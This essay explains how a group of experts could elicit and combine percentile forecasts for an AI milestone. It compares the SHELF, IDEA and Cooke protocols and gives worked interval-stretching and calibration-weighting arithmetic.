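An annual survey of AI benchmarks could compare methods by randomly asking half its respondents for separate percentiles and the other half for probabilities in bins. One year wouldn't be enough, because every respondent faces the same outcomes. Suppose one format typically produces an 80% interval 20 points wide and the other produces one 40 points wide with the same centre. If the result lies one point outside the narrower interval, the interval scores are 30 and 40, and the narrower format does better because lower scores are better. If the result lies three points outside, the scores are 50 and 40, and the wider format does better. Since a two-point difference on a single benchmark could reverse the ranking, the organisers would need several years of results on questions that don't all depend on the same advance.

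## How would a group elicit percentiles for an AI milestone?

Most published AI forecasts come from groups, whose members may read the question differently, defer to the most famous person in the room or copy one another's dates. A better question alone can't solve these problems. Researchers in fields such as food safety and conservation handle them with a protocol, a fixed series of steps for questioning experts and combining their answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, discuss three established protocols: the Sheffield framework (SHELF), IDEA and Cooke's method. The three have had more than a hundred commissioned applications in total, but Hanea and her co-authors know of no experiment large enough to compare them properly.

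### The Sheffield framework

In SHELF, experts meet and agree on one probability distribution. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes a workshop that the statistician Tony O'Hagan, who developed SHELF with Jeremy Oakley, ran for the UK Department of Health. Five experts forecast how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of evidence, and started on the forecast at 2:15 p.m.

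Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest values she finds plausible. The facilitator asks her to imagine hearing that the truth lies just outside her range, and if she could believe it, she should widen the range. She then gives her median and her quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). The experts see each other's full answers only after these steps.

This order is meant to control self-generated anchors. The expert writes down a low number and a high one before choosing her median, and O'Hagan expects their effects to cancel out. His expectation is a judgement, and the experiments that varied the order of best estimates and bounds found no significant effect on the width or hit rate of people's intervals.

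SHELF also avoids giving experts an anchor in the private round by not asking for the probability of any particular value. In ten of his training courses, O'Hagan asked participants how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and how likely it was that there were more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. Similarly, asking AI researchers about 2060 before 2030 might make them predict a later date for a milestone.

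He prefers quartiles to outer percentiles because he doubts that people can judge small probabilities. In another exercise, participants gave a journey time that they were sure a taxi to Heathrow Airport would not exceed. Some were asked to be 95% sure and others "almost sure". The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in each group. The sample was small, but the result fits the idea that people pay little attention to the stated probability.

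A SHELF expert therefore never states a 10th or 90th percentile, so the analyst has to read them off a fitted curve. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an expert puts her lower quartile, median and upper quartile for an AI milestone at 2.5, 5 and 10 years away. A log-normal curve puts her 90th percentile in 2045, and a gamma curve in about 2042. She avoids a judgement she might make badly, but her upper tail depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

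After discussing their differences, the experts agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing them all. O'Hagan reports that his groups have always reached agreement. The facilitator may then choose three values and ask for the observer's probability that the true value exceeds each one. O'Hagan thinks these new numbers do little harm because the experts have already heard so many, but those include one another's medians, which could also be anchors.

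Discussion can also make a tail thinner. Four of the five health experts had privately given at least a 25% chance to a rise of more than 4%, yet the group settled on 20%. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for this, but regrets that the written record doesn't include them.

Much depends on the facilitator noticing and challenging such changes. According to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job, but O'Hagan's paper calls for someone with experience of both SHELF and managing groups.

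### IDEA: two private rounds

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't require experts to agree. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately answers the four-step question, giving a low value, a high value, a best guess and her confidence in the range. She then sees everyone's answers under code names, discusses them with the group and privately answers again. An analyst averages the second set of answers.

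Hemming and her co-authors recommend withholding past data and trends until after the first round to keep experts from anchoring on them. SHELF provides its dossier first, so that experts don't rely on whatever evidence comes to mind. For an AI milestone, it seems sensible to provide current test scores and past rates of progress at the start but withhold other people's forecast dates, though many AI researchers will already have seen some of those.

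Discussion helps most clearly by exposing misunderstandings. One group estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would find in each two-minute survey of a stretch of the Great Barrier Reef. The group's best guesses averaged 10.16 before discussion. Only three members changed their answers afterward, but the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

That question was part of a larger test in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The researchers randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. On the 13 questions with known outcomes, the typical group's 80% intervals contained the true answer 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, though the second-round intervals were no wider on average.

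The improvement was only from nine hits out of thirteen to ten. The study had no control group, so people may have improved simply because they had a second try. When the researchers combined all 58 participants into one large group, its hit rate stayed at 69%.

Hemming and colleagues found little sign that participants copied each other. Participants mostly kept their first answers, typically changing their best guess on three of the thirteen questions and their interval on seven. Making first estimates privately may keep people from anchoring on the group's numbers but leave them anchored to their own. Still, 36 of the 44 people who changed a best guess became more accurate overall.

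### Stretching an interval to 80%

IDEA's analysts use linear stretching to convert the experts' ranges to a common confidence level. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper bounds, C is the expert's confidence and S is the standard level, the new bounds are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an expert gives a lower bound of 2028, a best estimate of 2032 and an upper bound of 2045, and is 60% confident that the milestone will fall between the bounds. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from 2032 by 80/60, or 4/3. The upper bound moves from 2045 to 2049, and the lower bound moves from 2028 to September 2026, four months before the expert made the forecast.

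Hemming and colleagues replace impossible values with the nearest possible one. Here that would put the lower bound on the day the question was asked, which would mean a 10% chance that the milestone arrived immediately.

One alternative is to stretch the logarithm of the waiting time. If l, b and u are the waits until the lower bound, best guess and upper bound, the new waits are

lower wait = b × (l/b)^(S/C)

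upper wait = b × (u/b)^(S/C)

Stretching changes the expert's waits from 1, 5 and 18 years to about 0.6, 5 and 27.6 years, so her interval now runs from mid-2027 to 2054. The lower bound can no longer fall before the date the question was asked, because a wait calculated this way is always positive.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes her uncertainty grows in proportion on a logarithmic scale. If it follows a bell curve on that scale, the exponent should be 1.52 instead of 4/3.

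| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own range, 60% confidence | 2028 | 2045 |
| Linear stretching to 80% | September 2026 | 2049 |
| Stretching the logarithm by 4/3 | August 2027 | 2054 |
| Stretching the logarithm by 1.52 | June 2027 | 2062 |

Hemming and colleagues use the linear rule because, in their experience, fitting a curve makes little difference to the charts or the discussion that follows. But for this expert, the choice of rule changes the upper bound by thirteen years.

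The group can't tell from any of these rules how she would divide the 40% outside her range. If she thinks the chance of arrival is 10% before 2028 and 30% after 2045, then 2028 is already her 10th percentile and only the upper bound should move. IDEA lets experts correct a stretched interval in the second round. Asking directly for the 10th and 90th percentiles would be simpler, though Hemming and colleagues warn that many experts find such questions hard, especially without a facilitator.

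### Weighting experts by known answers

Organisers can't easily tell in advance whose intervals to trust. In the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise correlated significantly with accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men's.

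Cooke's method instead tests the experts, who don't discuss their answers. Each one usually gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantity of interest and for several seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95th percentile, and 5% above it. Let pᵢ be these expected shares, sᵢ the shares observed and N the number of seed questions. Cooke measures the mismatch as

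D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch of at least D by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how concentrated her distributions are. Experts with calibration scores below a chosen cut-off get no weight. The group forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

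The method penalizes overprecision heavily. Suppose that, on 20 seed questions, one expert has 2, 8, 8 and 2 answers in the four ranges, so their 90% intervals contained the truth 80% of the time. Another has 4, 6, 6 and 4, so theirs contained it 60% of the time. Their calibration scores are about 0.62 and 0.006, so the first expert would get roughly 100 times the weight of the second if their distributions were equally concentrated.

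Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies, in which weighted forecasts were usually better calibrated and more informative than equally weighted ones. O'Hagan objects that such comparisons use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions, not on the quantities people want to know.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares Cooke's method with SHELF on seed questions. Cooke's method had the better Brier score, and SHELF had the better logarithmic and quadratic scores. Only three experts took part, so these results are no basis for choosing between the methods.

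Cooke's weights could be badly misleading for AI questions because the outcomes are correlated. If every pair of the 20 seed questions has a correlation of 0.3, together they provide about as much information as three independent questions. Using N = 3 in the formula raises the two experts' scores to about 0.97 and 0.60 and shrinks the first expert's advantage from 100:1 to about 1.6:1.

### What past answers can correct

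Organisers can also use an expert's record to widen her intervals. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 she gives 2028, 2032 and 2045 as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and that 20 of the last 40 intervals she gave with 80% confidence contained the true value. If the misses fell equally often above and below her intervals, a 50% hit rate suggests her intervals should be 1.9 times as wide. On the logarithmic scale, that moves her 90th percentile from 2045 to 2084.

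But forty questions give only a rough estimate of the correction. Even if the answers are independent, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%, which would put her corrected 90th percentile anywhere from the mid-2050s to after 2200. Using the whole panel's record would give a steadier estimate, but it would widen the intervals of members whose intervals were already wide enough. And an expert who has seen her own record may already have widened her new interval, in which case the organisers would be correcting the same error twice.

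The choice of past questions matters at least as much as their number. Cooke's method and correction by hit rate both assume that performance on the test questions predicts performance on the real one. Hanea and colleagues note that little is known about what makes a good test question. They recommend questions from the same subject in the same format, because there is no reason to think skill at one kind of task carries over to another.

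That advice counts against using trivia questions. An AI researcher who is too sure of the area of Singapore may still have a good sense of how uncertain AI progress is. Short-term AI questions are closer in subject, but an expert forecasting next year's test scores can mostly assume that present methods will continue to work, an assumption that is in doubt for a date decades away. Economists' growth forecasts were overconfident only at longer range. If an expert's intervals are too narrow on short-term questions, the group therefore has good reason to distrust their long-term tails, but good short-term calibration is only weak evidence that those tails are wide enough.

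Organisers could test long-range forecasting by showing experts disguised data on an old technology's first ten years and asking when it passed some later threshold. They could score the forecasts immediately, though the test would fail if the experts recognised the technology.

Language models could answer many more test questions than a human panel, at little cost. But when they were used in place of cybersecurity experts, their estimates showed less uncertainty than the experts' estimates. A group would need to check that a model is well calibrated on questions settled after its training data ends, since that data might contain the answers to older ones. Several copies of one model would share most of their errors, so agreement among them would be weak evidence.

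### From a question to a published forecast

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 eight researchers forecast when AI will be able to carry out a three-month research project. The table gives a procedure that combines parts of the three protocols, along with the support for each step.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Write a precise settlement rule | Clearing up misread questions produced some of the largest improvements in the Great Barrier Reef study |
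| Ask for the chance of "never" | Judgement, though the arithmetic shows how much it can move the 90th percentile |
| Ask for reasons for early and late arrival | Judgement |
| Ask for the early and late dates separately | A small experiment in which overconfidence fell |
| Ask for the median last | Judgement; experiments found no significant effect of order on intervals |
| Check with fixed-year questions | Surveys show that the two formats disagree, but not which is right |
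| Keep first estimates private | Experiments show that other people's guesses move estimates |
| Discuss, then revise privately | Slightly better hit rates, without a control group |
| Report both rounds | Judgement |

The organisers first set the rule for settling the forecasts. AI reaches the milestone when one system, without human help, completes at least 80 of 100 sealed machine learning projects that each took a skilled researcher about three months. The organisers name an institute to run the test every year, so that the milestone isn't missed for lack of testing, and a second institute in case the first closes. The arrival date is the day the system finishes, not the day the institute publishes the result.

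The organisers then train the experts with a few practice questions, because written instructions may not be enough. The European Food Safety Authority once emailed detailed instructions to a panel, but O'Hagan says the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not fully understood them.

Each expert now works alone. One gives a 4% chance that AI won't reach the milestone by 2127, which the organisers treat as "never". If she had said 10% or more, they would have accepted "no such year" as her 90th percentile. She writes that the milestone could come early because AI may soon speed up its own development, or late because present methods may stop improving or governments may restrict training. She then gives 2028 as her 10th percentile, 2045 as her 90th and 2032 as her median, all of which take into account the 4% chance of "never".

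The organisers next ask the expert for the probability that the milestone arrives by the start of 2030 and by the start of 2040. They give each expert different years so that the panel doesn't share one anchor. A smooth curve through her earlier percentiles implies 34% and 83%, but she answers 20% and 70%. The facilitator shows her the conflict and lets her resolve it. She decides she trusts her probabilities more and changes her percentiles to 2029, 2034 and 2060, which fit both probabilities.

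The facilitator can also check the hazard, which for a milestone is the chance that it arrives in the coming year if it hasn't arrived yet. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, British guidance on questioning experts about patients' long-term survival, adapts SHELF to ask about the hazard as well as survival. The expert's new answers imply a hazard of about 11% a year between 2030 and 2034 and about 5% a year between 2040 and 2060. The facilitator asks whether she believes the hazard would fall. She does, because a wait that long would suggest that present methods had failed.

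When everyone has finished, the organisers circulate the experts' reasons without their dates. One researcher with a median of 2070 realises that he misread the rule and thought the AI also had to choose its own research questions. The experts privately revise their answers, then see each other's dates under code names and revise again. If an expert changes her answer only after seeing the dates, she may be anchoring on them or sensibly learning from her colleagues. Collecting the two revisions separately at least shows how much the answers changed after the experts saw the dates.

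The facilitator should be suspicious if the medians converge without any new argument. Suppose each expert's own distribution has a standard deviation of 8 years, and discussion reduces the standard deviation of their medians from 10 years to 4. If the linear pool is roughly a bell curve, its 80% interval shrinks from about 33 years to 23, even though no individual has become more certain. O'Hagan treats such unexplained narrowing as a possible sign of groupthink.

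The organisers publish the settlement rule and the group's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles from both rounds, along with the probability that the milestone is never reached and the pooling method. They include each expert's anonymised answers and reasons, so readers can see whether a late 90th percentile comes from doubts that most of the panel shares or from one dissenter. If they widened an expert's interval because of her past hit rate, they publish the original next to it.
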